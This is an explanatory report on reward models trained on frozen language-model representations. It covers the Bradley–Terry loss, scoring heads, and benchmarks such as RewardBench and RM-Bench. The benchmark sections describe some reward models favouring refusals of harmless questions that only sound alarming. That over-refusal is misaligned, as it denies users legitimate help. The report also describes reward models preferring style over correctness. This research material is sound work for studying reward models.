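# Reward models built on frozen language-model representations, and how they relate to safety classification

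## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to build one on frozen representations?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer from a language model (a neural network that writes text) and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on judgements of which of two answers is better, so that the better answer usually gets the higher reward. The reward model is normally a language model too, with a scoring layer in place of its usual output. Training the whole network takes a lot of computing. Developers can use much less by freezing the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and training only a small scoring layer on the network's representations, the vectors it computes on its way to an output. Engineers build many safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, the same way. A reward model and a safety classifier can therefore use the same vectors, which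 raises the question of how much of what one learns is useful to the other.

### What reward models are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that comes after a model has learned to predict text. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Human labellers see a prompt with two or more answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a copy of the language model on these judgements until it can predict which of two texts a person would prefer. This copy is the reward model, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers receive higher scores from it. Developers use these scores because labellers could not judge all the answers that a training run produces. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning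 from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

Reward models are also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Developers can also use these scores to filter training data. They sample several answers to each prompt, keep those with the highest scores, and train the language model further on those. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the makers of Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Apple Intelligence all used a version of this method.

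The data in each case are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of them marked as preferred. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. The preferred answer says that they generate the cell's energy through respiration. The other answer is longer and uses many technical terms, but it wrongly says that mitochondria make proteins by translating messenger RNA, which is the work of ribosomes. A reward model called RM-Mistral-7B scored the preferred answer 1.23 and the other −0.92.

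The usual training loss for reward models, the Bradley–Terry loss, depends only on the difference between the two scores. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, training therefore does not fix where zero lies on the scale.

### Labelling text as safe or unsafe

Safety classification is the task of labelling a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe under a stated policy. The policy can be very detailed. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for answers, works from a list of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories. One of its examples concerns arson:

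- A request for arson techniques is an unsafe prompt.
- An answer that sets those techniques out is an unsafe answer.
- A refusal is a safe answer to the unsafe prompt, and so is an explanation of how investigators examine a fire.

An innocent request can also draw an unsafe answer, if the language model supplies more than the user wanted.

Safe answers to unsafe prompts cause most of the trouble because datasets label them differently. Under *HaloGuard 2.0*'s rules, the label of an answer depends on the answer alone. *BeaverTails* (2023), a large set of human safety judgements, had annotators look at the question and answer together, and its guidelines describe the safest answer as the one that best removes the risk in the question. A refusal to help with arson is safe under both rules. But *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that many other moderation datasets treat the intent behind the prompt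 as a safety matter in itself, so a classifier that has learned one convention will score worse under the other. People also disagree within a single convention. *CourtGuard* cites an agreement rate of 81.68% among the *BeaverTails* annotators on the safe-or-unsafe label.

*WildGuard* (2024) splits the problem into three tasks, which are to judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The arson case shows why the last two are separate, since the account of fire investigation is harmless but isn't a refusal. In practice, classifiers do confuse the prompt with the answer. In tests for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for South-East Asian languages, the best classifier labelled answers with and without the prompt. It was more likely to flag an answer when given a harmful prompt too, whether or not the answer was harmful.

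Preference data contains similar cases in a different form. RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, has 200 pairs in which a refusal counts as better than dangerous or offensive text. In another 250 pairs, the question merely contains alarming words, and a proper reply counts as better than a refusal. But a pair doesn't record whether each answer is safe. Under the *BeaverTails* guidelines, for example, a flat refusal and an answer that adds advice, facts and legal grounds are both labeled safe, although the refusal ranks lower.

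### Hidden states, backbones and heads

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes the result for a model with *L* layers as a plain sum:

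$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are the contributions of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state (papers also use the terms embedding, activation and residual stream). The last token of an answer comes after all the others, so attention can carry information from the whole prompt and answer into its hidden state. Designers therefore often use this one vector to represent the entire text.

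When the model is writing, it multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix to score each of the tens of thousands of tokens that could come next. To support good predictions, the hidden state has to reflect a lot about the text so far, such as its subject, its tone and whether it is in the middle of a refusal. Other small models can use that information too. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, point to the long record of such vectors in text classification, which began well before today's language models. They add that the vectors need no extra computation when the model that wrote the answer has already produced them.

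A language model in this role is the backbone, and the small trained model on top of it is a head, or probe. What passes between them is the representation, also called the features: one or more hidden states, combined into a vector of fixed length. The simplest reward head is linear,

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where *h* is the representation, *w* holds one trained weight for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. A linear head for safety has the same form, with a cut-off that turns the number into a label.

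Designers must also choose which layers to read. Nadaf applied the trained *w* of two finished reward models to the hidden states of every layer, to see where the gap between preferred and rejected answers appears. In Skywork-Reward, which has 32 layers, the gap reached half its final size about nine-tenths of the way through the layers on average. In ArmoRM (Wang, Xiong and colleagues), it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of question. Earlier layers may still hold the relevant information along a different direction, which the final *w* would miss. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reads six layers instead of relying on one. From each layer it takes the hidden state at the end of the answer and the average over the answer's tokens, which gives a representation of 30,720 numbers for a backbone of 4 billion parameters (4B).

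### Three ways to train on top of a backbone

Reward models with this structure differ in how much the training on preferences changes the backbone.

The standard way to train a reward model updates the whole language model. *CRISP* (2026), which concerns culturally appropriate answers, adds a new linear head to Qwen3, an open language model, and trains the head and all of Qwen3 together on preference pairs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to train fewer weights. It trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The hidden states still change, so this report groups LoRA-trained reward models with fully trained ones.

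The opposite choice is to freeze the backbone without training it further. *OR Else* used a compressed Llama model of about a billion parameters as the backbone and trained only a head of about one million parameters on preferences. Sun and colleagues freeze the backbone so that people without specialist hardware can do research on reward models. They compute the vectors once and store them. Training and testing a small neural head on 10,000 stored examples then took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 4,755 seconds on a graphics card to train and test the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with LoRA. A frozen backbone may still have had preference training, because companies usually train their chat models this way before releasing them.

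A preference-adapted backbone falls between the two. Developers first train the backbone on preference pairs, then freeze it and fit new heads. ArmoRM, an early example, freezes the 8-billion-parameter backbone of an existing reward model and adds a linear layer that gives 19 separate scores for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. Once the hidden states were saved to disk, a CPU was enough to fit that layer. Multi-Head ProbeRM first adapts Qwen3 with LoRA on 95,017 preference pairs. It then freezes the result and fits five linear heads on answers that two other language models had graded from 1 to 5. The heads score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context, and the reward is the average of the five scores.

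Published work uses the word "frozen" for both of these last two set-ups. The full title of *Multi-Head ProbeRM* includes the phrase "from Frozen Model Representations", although the backbone is trained on some 95,000 preference pairs before it is frozen. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this first stage. With it, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.02% for the 4B model and 68.06% for the 8B model. With features from Qwen3 without the adaptation, the averages were 64.68% and 66.00%. The loss is modest, but using the higher figures to judge an unadapted language model's features would overrate them by one to two points.

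### One score, many features

The linear head discards much of the information in the representation. In Skywork-Reward, it reduces the 4,096 entries of *h* to a single number, *r*. Changing *h* in any of the 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to *w* leaves *r* unchanged, so two answers can have very different representations and the same reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues observe that a fluent answer with a factual error and a correct answer with a gap in it may score alike for unrelated reasons. In the mitochondria pair, the better answer was both more accurate and shorter, and we cannot tell from the scores of 1.23 and −0.92 which of these differences the reward model responded to.

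The features keep much of the information that the score discards, and a new head can recover it. ArmoRM computes 19 scores from one frozen representation, and a small network weights them according to the prompt. The combination scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied the backbone. In Multi-Head ProbeRM, the adapted backbone with its own reward head averaged 61.25% at 4B, and five new heads raised that to 66.02%. Both gains come partly from new labels that the original heads were not trained on. Splitting the score into five contributed little to the Multi-Head ProbeRM gain, since a single new head trained on the average of the five grades reached 65.85%.

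One can also change the score without changing the features. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that edits only *w* to make a trained reward model less biased toward, for example, length or sycophancy. The hidden states stay the same, so any other head on the same backbone would work as before.

A reward model's features can contain information that its score doesn't use. Huo and colleagues froze a range of trained reward models and fitted new classifiers to their representations, including one that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. High accuracy on that test means that harm can be detected from *h*, but it doesn't show whether *w · h* goes down when an answer is harmful, because the new classifier has its own weights and may rely on directions that *w* ignores.

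## How does preference data train a scoring head on fixed features?

Developers first run every prompt and answer through the frozen backbone and store the resulting vectors. They then train the scoring head on those vectors and the preference labels.

### From text to stored vectors

The backbone's input is the prompt and answer joined into one text. Developers cut long texts to a maximum length, but must keep the part where the two answers differ. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained heads on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations from Anthropic in which a person chose between two final replies. An earlier version kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. In 615 of 8,000 held-out pairs, this removed the only text that differed, so the two hidden states were identical and no head could rank them. Kirin now keeps the last 384 tokens.

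One pass computes the hidden states of every layer, so trying several layers takes little extra compute. Reward models usually use the top layer, but this isn't always the best choice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested linear probes on three reward benchmarks, using models that take images as well as text. At every model size, a probe a few layers below the top did better than one on the last layer, probably because the last layer is specialised for predicting the next token. The layer hardly mattered when *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used the hidden states of Qwen3-4B to predict the reward that the model would go on to earn. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.807 at layer 1 and 0.823 at layer 13, and it peaked at layer 19. This result may not carry over to preferences, because predicting expected reward is not the same as ranking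 two answers.

Designers then pool the hidden states into one vector. The simplest method takes only the last token's hidden state, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) does. Another method averages over all tokens with equal weight, so one dangerous sentence in a long answer may barely change the average. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods in best-of-N sampling from Llama2-7B, using four sets of test prompts and two automatic measures of harm. On the Salad-Bench prompts, 35.2% of the model's ordinary answers were unsafe by one measure. Choosing answers by a last-token reward lowered the figure to 17.7%, but choosing by a token-average reward raised it to 43.4%. Averaging did worse than the last-token method in seven of the eight comparisons.

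Including the prompt in the average causes a further problem. Kirin notes that because the two replies differ in length, the conversation they share has a different weight in each average and doesn't cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. An average over the answer alone can still help when joined to the last token's state. Wang and colleagues report that this improved Multi-Head ProbeRM by 0.4 to 0.7 points over using the end-of-answer state by itself.

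The next step is to standardise the features. For entry *j* of the vector,

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over the training answers. Developers reuse the same two numbers for every new answer. Subtracting the mean makes no difference to a linear head trained on pairs, because it cancels between the two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation does matter. Some entries of a hidden state have much larger values than others, and without this step they would dominate the early stages of training.

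The stored data can be large but are manageable. Sun and colleagues describe a training set of 40,000 prompts with ten answers each and 2,048 numbers per answer, which takes up about 3.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Their test set has 2,000 prompts with 500 answers each. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, used about 16 hours of GPU time to compute the vectors for each combination of dataset and answering model. They then trained more than 12,000 reward models on CPUs. Gemma 2B produced all the vectors, although six models wrote the answers, so the backbone need not be the model that wrote the text.

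### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual loss comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which statisticians have used to rank sports teams. Each competitor *i* has a positive strength $u_i$ and beats competitor *j* with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$. In a reward model, the competitors are answers and the strength of an answer is $e^r$, where *r* is its reward. If $r^+$ is the reward of the preferred answer and $r^-$ that of the other, the model gives

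$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+}+e^{r^-}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}} = \sigma(r^+-r^-)$$

The second step divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{r^+}$. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, it maps 0 to 0.50, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12. The scores of the two mitochondria answers in the previous section differ by 2.15, which corresponds to a 90% probability that a person would prefer the correct one.

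Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, derive the loss by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all *n* choices is a product, and taking its logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

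For one pair, the loss is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the scores are equal. It approaches zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other answer's, and grows without limit as that score falls further below.

Sun, Shen and Ton assume that each answer has a true value and that each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias. If the difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is Louis Thurstone's older model from 1927, which uses a different curve in place of σ.

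The 1952 method estimates a separate strength for each competitor, which requires many contests. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, could use it because it had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In preference data, an answer usually appears in only one comparison, and a new answer has appeared in none. A. Springall's 1973 extension solves this by computing strength from measured features of the competitor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore treats Springall's version as the better foundation for reward modelling. With a frozen backbone, the features are the stored representation.

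*Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that once the score depends on features, the two answers in a comparison don't need to share a prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton tested this with an existing reward model in place of human annotators. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, mainly because two answers to the same prompt were often so close in quality that the labels were unreliable. The simulated annotator's error rate depended only on the gap in quality. People might find it harder to compare a poem with a tax calculation than to compare two poems, which would reduce the benefit.

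### A linear head turns the problem into logistic regression

For a pair scored by the linear head $r = w\cdot h + b$, let $d = h^+ - h^-$ be the difference between the two representations. The constant *b* cancels, and the difference in reward is $w\cdot d$. The loss for the pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log\sigma(w\cdot d) = \log\left(1+e^{-w\cdot d}\right)$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each pair contributes one row of data, *d*, and the outcome is always "yes, the first answer won". Any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value in both representations, so it cancels out of *d* and has no effect on training.

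The loss is convex in *w* because its matrix of second derivatives, $\sigma(w\cdot d)\,(1-\sigma(w\cdot d))\,dd^{\top}$, gives a curvature of zero or more in every direction. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum above the global one, and two people who fit the same linear head to the same vectors should reach the same minimum loss if both run the fit to completion. In a draft of Kirin's paper, three of the four fits had stopped early, and their results changed with the number of processor threads. When Kirin ran them to completion, one thread and eight gave identical results.

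A scoring head can overfit even when its loss is convex. With 4,096 features and 2,000 pairs, some *w* will almost always rank every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. Scaling that *w* up then pushes the loss towards zero. Developers keep *w* from growing this way by adding a penalty on its size or by stopping the training early.

Swapping the two answers changes *d* to −*d* and "yes" to "no", which leaves the loss unchanged, so mirrored copies of the pairs add nothing to the training of a linear head. They inflate test accuracy if a pair is in the training data and its mirror image is in the test data, because a head that has fitted one is also right about the other. Kirin reported an accuracy of 84.5% in the first version of the paper, which had this flaw. After each pair and its mirror image were kept on the same side of the split and the truncation was corrected,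 the accuracy was 61.5%.

### One training step by hand

Suppose that the representation has only two entries, with $h^+ = (3, 1)$ for the preferred answer and $h^- = (2, 1.5)$ for the other. The difference is $d = (1, -0.5)$. Gradient descent repeatedly moves *w* in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For this loss, each step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot d)\big)\,d$$

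where η is the step size, here 1. Training starts from $w = (0, 0)$, so both answers score zero, the predicted preference is σ(0) = 0.50 and the loss is 0.693. The factor in brackets is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Half of *d* is (0.5, −0.25), and this is the new *w*.

The preferred answer now scores 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, and the other scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.625. The gap is 0.625, which raises the predicted preference to 0.65 and lowers the loss to 0.429. A second step on the same pair is smaller, because the factor has fallen to 0.35:

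| | *w* | Score gap | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| After one step | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.429 |
| After two steps | (0.849, −0.424) | 1.061 | 0.74 | 0.297 |

The factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and it rises towards 1 as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen answer's. With $w = (-1, 0.5)$, for example, the pair above would have a factor of 0.78. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the factor as largest for pairs with similar scores, which is not quite right. Pairs that the head ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. This is useful if the labels are right, but it also gives extra influence to pairs that an annotator mislabelled.

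Real training uses thousands of pairs, and the number needed grows with the number of features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed a linear reward on fixed features. They assumed that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with some true weights $w^*$. For *n* pairs and *p* features, the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy the following with probability at least 1 − δ, where *C* is a constant:

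$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w-w^*)\cdot d_i\big)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{p+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the score gap over the training pairs. Halving the bound takes about four times as many pairs. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of differences found in the training pairs, and an answer unlike any in those pairs may receive a badly wrong score. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which always choosing the highest-scoring answer gives poor results however many pairs there are. To remedy this, they lower the scores of answers that the data cover poorly.

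### Linear heads, small networks and trees

The head doesn't have to be linear. The main alternatives are a small neural network and gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors that remain. For a backbone with 2,048 features, they compare as follows:

| Head | Size | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,048 weights and a constant | Each feature changes the score at a fixed rate |
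| Small neural network | About 0.6 to 1 million weights | One feature can alter the effect of another |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Typically 100 or more small trees | Thresholds on features and combinations of them, with scores that move in steps |

The lower figure for neural networks is from Sun and colleagues, whose network has three layers with 256 hidden units. The higher one is from *OR Else*, whose network has one hidden layer of 512 units.

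A linear head can't make the effect of one feature depend on another, which is a problem for scoring refusals. Suppose one feature records whether the prompt is harmful and another records whether the answer is a refusal. People prefer a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a proper answer if it isn't. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the first feature cancels when their scores are compared. This leaves one fixed weight for refusing, which will be wrong for one kind of prompt. A neural network or a tree can make the effect of refusing depend on the prompt. A linear head is enough if one of the backbone's features already records whether a refusal is appropriate.

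Trees split on one feature at a time, so they are poor at capturing a signal spread thinly over thousands of features. But they don't need standardised inputs, and they train quickly. Sun and colleagues trained and tested a boosted-tree model from the LightGBM library in 8 seconds, less than a third of the time their neural network took.

In Kirin, using a small neural network instead of a linear head modestly improved accuracy on human preferences. The backbone was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that passes each token through its layers four times. The linear head ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, and the neural network 64.9%. About one point of that difference came from compressing the features to 512 dimensions before training, since a linear head on the compressed features reached 62.5%.

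Kirin also tried a network that took both answers at once. Such a network can express circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which separate scores can't. It reached 65.6%, 0.7 points higher than scoring each answer separately. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was 0.0 to 1.4 points, so the experiment didn't settle whether comparing answers directly helps. Scoring answers one by one seems to lose little here, and it produces the separate scores that best-of-N sampling needs.

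### Ratings of single answers

Some datasets contain ratings, such as 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, instead of choices between answers. Developers can fit a head to these ratings by regression, minimising the squared error $(w\cdot h + b - t)^2$, where *t* is the rating. The heads of ArmoRM and Multi-Head ProbeRM are trained on ratings. The constant *b* no longer cancels, so the scores have the same scale as the ratings.

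Accurate ratings also produce accurate rankings. If every predicted rating is within 0.5 of the true one, the head will correctly order any two answers whose true ratings differ by more than 1. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a related result for averages, showing that reducing the squared error lowers an upper bound on the expected error in pairwise preferences. Neither result guarantees the correct order for answers of nearly equal quality, because a small error can reverse it.

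Regression may work better than the Bradley–Terry loss when answers have both ratings and preference labels. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two methods on the HelpSteer2 dataset, which has both, using reward models built from many different language models. Regression did much better, although earlier work on models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. Ratings carry more information because they record how far apart two answers are. The preference version of the dataset also leaves out pairs that annotators couldn't tell apart, so the two methods didn't learn from quite the same data.

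### Answers that won and answers that lost

Sun, Shen and Ton use another method, which splits up the pairs. They label each preferred answer "won" and each rejected answer "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's logit, its output before the sigmoid, serves as the reward. Any standard classifier will do, including boosted trees.

Their argument is that a reward model used for choosing answers only has to put them in the right order. Formally, the learned reward $\hat r$ must satisfy

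$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

for any two answers with different true rewards *r*. This holds whenever $\hat r$ is a strictly increasing function of *r*. True rewards of 1, 2 and 5 and learned rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 lead best-of-N sampling to the same answer, although the gaps are quite different.

The chance of winning has this property under the Bradley–Terry model. An answer of strength $u_i$ beats an opponent of strength $u_j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, which rises with $u_i$. The average over opponents also rises with $u_i$, so among answers that face the same range of opponents, a stronger answer always has a higher chance of winning. The logit rises with that chance, so it gives the same order. In preference data, the opponents are usually other answers to the same prompt, so the argument covers the ranking of answers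 within a prompt. It may not hold across prompts, because a win against weak answers to one prompt may mean less than a loss against strong answers to another.

Kirin's results fit this well. A linear classifier trained on single replies labelled only 54.9% of them correctly as chosen or rejected. Its scores ranked the two replies correctly in 60.8% of pairs, compared with 61.5% for the head trained on differences, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

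Sun, Shen and Ton found a larger difference, favouring the classifiers. They judged each reward model by how much it improved answers when choosing the best of 500. Classifiers generally did better than a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels probably contain more errors than that. But the labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model, and Kirin's comparison on human choices showed no such advantage, so the evidence that classifiers do better on real data is still weak.

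Ranking answers correctly is also not enough for every use. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and which policy has the highest average can depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. For example, if three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 4, a language model that writes the first and third equally often averages 2.5, which is better than always writing the second. If the reward model gives the third answer 2.5 instead of 4, the order stays the same, but the average falls to 1.75 and always writing the second answer becomes the better policy.

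### What freezing rules out

If the backbone gives two answers the same representation, any head on those frozen features must give them the same score, whatever its form or training loss. A linear head can only reweight existing features. Networks and trees can also combine features, but they can't recover details of the text that the backbone discarded. Full training can change the backbone's layers to enlarge a distinction that was faint in the original hidden states.

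In the mitochondria example, the head can favour the correct answer for the right reason only if the representation reflects that the other answer is false. Otherwise, the head may still rank the pair correctly by relying on length or technical vocabulary, but it will then fail on a short, plain answer that is wrong. More preference pairs may show that length is a poor guide, but they can't supply the missing feature. Zhu and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this kind of error because it assumes the true reward is a linear function of the features.

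Low accuracy can have causes other than the features. The head in *OR Else* ranked only 60–61% of pairs correctly, even on the 8,000 pairs used to train it. With about a million weights, it could probably have memorised far more of them, so the three passes through the data and the dropout (randomly switching off hidden units during training) may have limited its accuracy as much as the features did. Trying another layer or a larger head on stored vectors takes little compute and can help identify the cause. If neither change helps, the remaining option is to train the backbone, which Sun and colleagues accept can give better results when there are plenty of clean labels.

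## How is a reward model's performance measured?

Most tests of a reward model measure how often it scores the better of two answers higher. These tests take little compute because they don't require training a language model. But developers use reward models to choose among many answers and to guide training, and a model that ranks pairs well can still do badly at either.

### Pairwise accuracy

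Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. For *n* pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 5, and adding a constant to both scores changes nothing.

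A reward model's accuracy *p*, measured on *n* response pairs, has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 70% accuracy on 1,000 pairs this is 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 73%. Comparisons between two reward models are more precise if both are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If two equally good models disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point.

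Disagreement between people also limits the accuracy that any model can reach. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's HH data. If a share *q* of people would choose the first answer in a pair, two random people agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, and a model that always predicts the majority choice matches a random person with probability equal to the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. Average agreement of 63% therefore puts the best possible accuracy between 63% and about 75%. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older preference test sets at 60–70%. Kirin's 64.9% on HH-RLHF may therefore be closer to the limit than it looks.

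### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench from pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a false statement. It has 2,985 pairs in four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Typical difference between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | One reply is clearly stronger |
| Chat Hard | 456 | One reply answers a slightly different question |
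| Safety | 740 | One reply refuses and the other complies |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | One piece of code or mathematics contains an error |

A reward model's score in each category is its pairwise accuracy, except that code and mathematics have equal weight within Reasoning. The overall score is a weighted average of the four categories and a fifth, Prior Sets, which contains about 17,200 pairs from older datasets and has half the weight of each of the others.

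*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) departs from this formula by leaving out Prior Sets and taking the plain mean of the other four categories. ArmoRM scores 90.4 in that paper's table and 89.0 in the original ArmoRM paper, with safety scores of 90.5 and 92.2 respectively. Weighting the safety subsets by size, as the benchmark's rules require, gives the lower safety score. Small differences between RewardBench scores from different papers may therefore reflect how the scores were calculated rather than how well the models perform.

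The safety category has five subsets. The results below are from 2024 and show three kinds of behaviour:

| Subset | Pairs | Better answer | ArmoRM | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | UltraRM-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | 93.0% | 93.0% | 18.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | 97.0% | 83.0% | 21.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Refusal | 100.0% | 80.5% | 66.2% |
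| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal | 79.4% | 90.4% | 37.5% |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Compliance | 87.2% | 41.6% | 94.8% |

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat tends to favour refusals, even for questions that only sound alarming, while UltraRM-13b tends to favour compliance, even with dangerous requests. A reward model that always favoured refusals would judge 490 of the 740 pairs correctly, or 66%, so a middling safety score is hard to interpret without the subset scores.

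The category tests whether a reward model favours refusals only when they are appropriate, which depends only partly on recognising unsafe text. In the 250 "should respond" pairs, both answers are normally safe, so a perfect safety classifier would give them the same label and have no basis for choosing between them.

In Chen and colleagues' November 2026 table, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the highest overall score, 93.8, and SteerLM-RM-70B has the highest safety score, 92.8. Scores this high make it hard to tell good reward models apart.

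### Harder benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made three main changes to the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The six categories are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. Ties prompts have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores.

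Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, though the drop can be much larger. Starling-RM-34B scored 81.4 on the original, and Wang, He and colleagues list it at 45.5 on RewardBench 2. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 models, lists RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

Each item in the safety category now has one correct answer, which declines the request, and three incorrect answers that comply. One prompt, for example, asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. A reward model that always scored refusals above compliance would get full marks, so this category, unlike the original, can't detect excessive refusal.

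*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a response's style can outweigh its substance in a reward model's score. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model scored a correct sentence about quantum superposition at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

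The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has one right and one wrong answer in each of three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer does.

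*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces recent scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 91.9% on easy pairs, 85.7% on normal ones and 70.1% on hard ones, an average of 82.6%. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B leads Chen and colleagues' RewardBench column, but an updated version of it scored only 42.1% on hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

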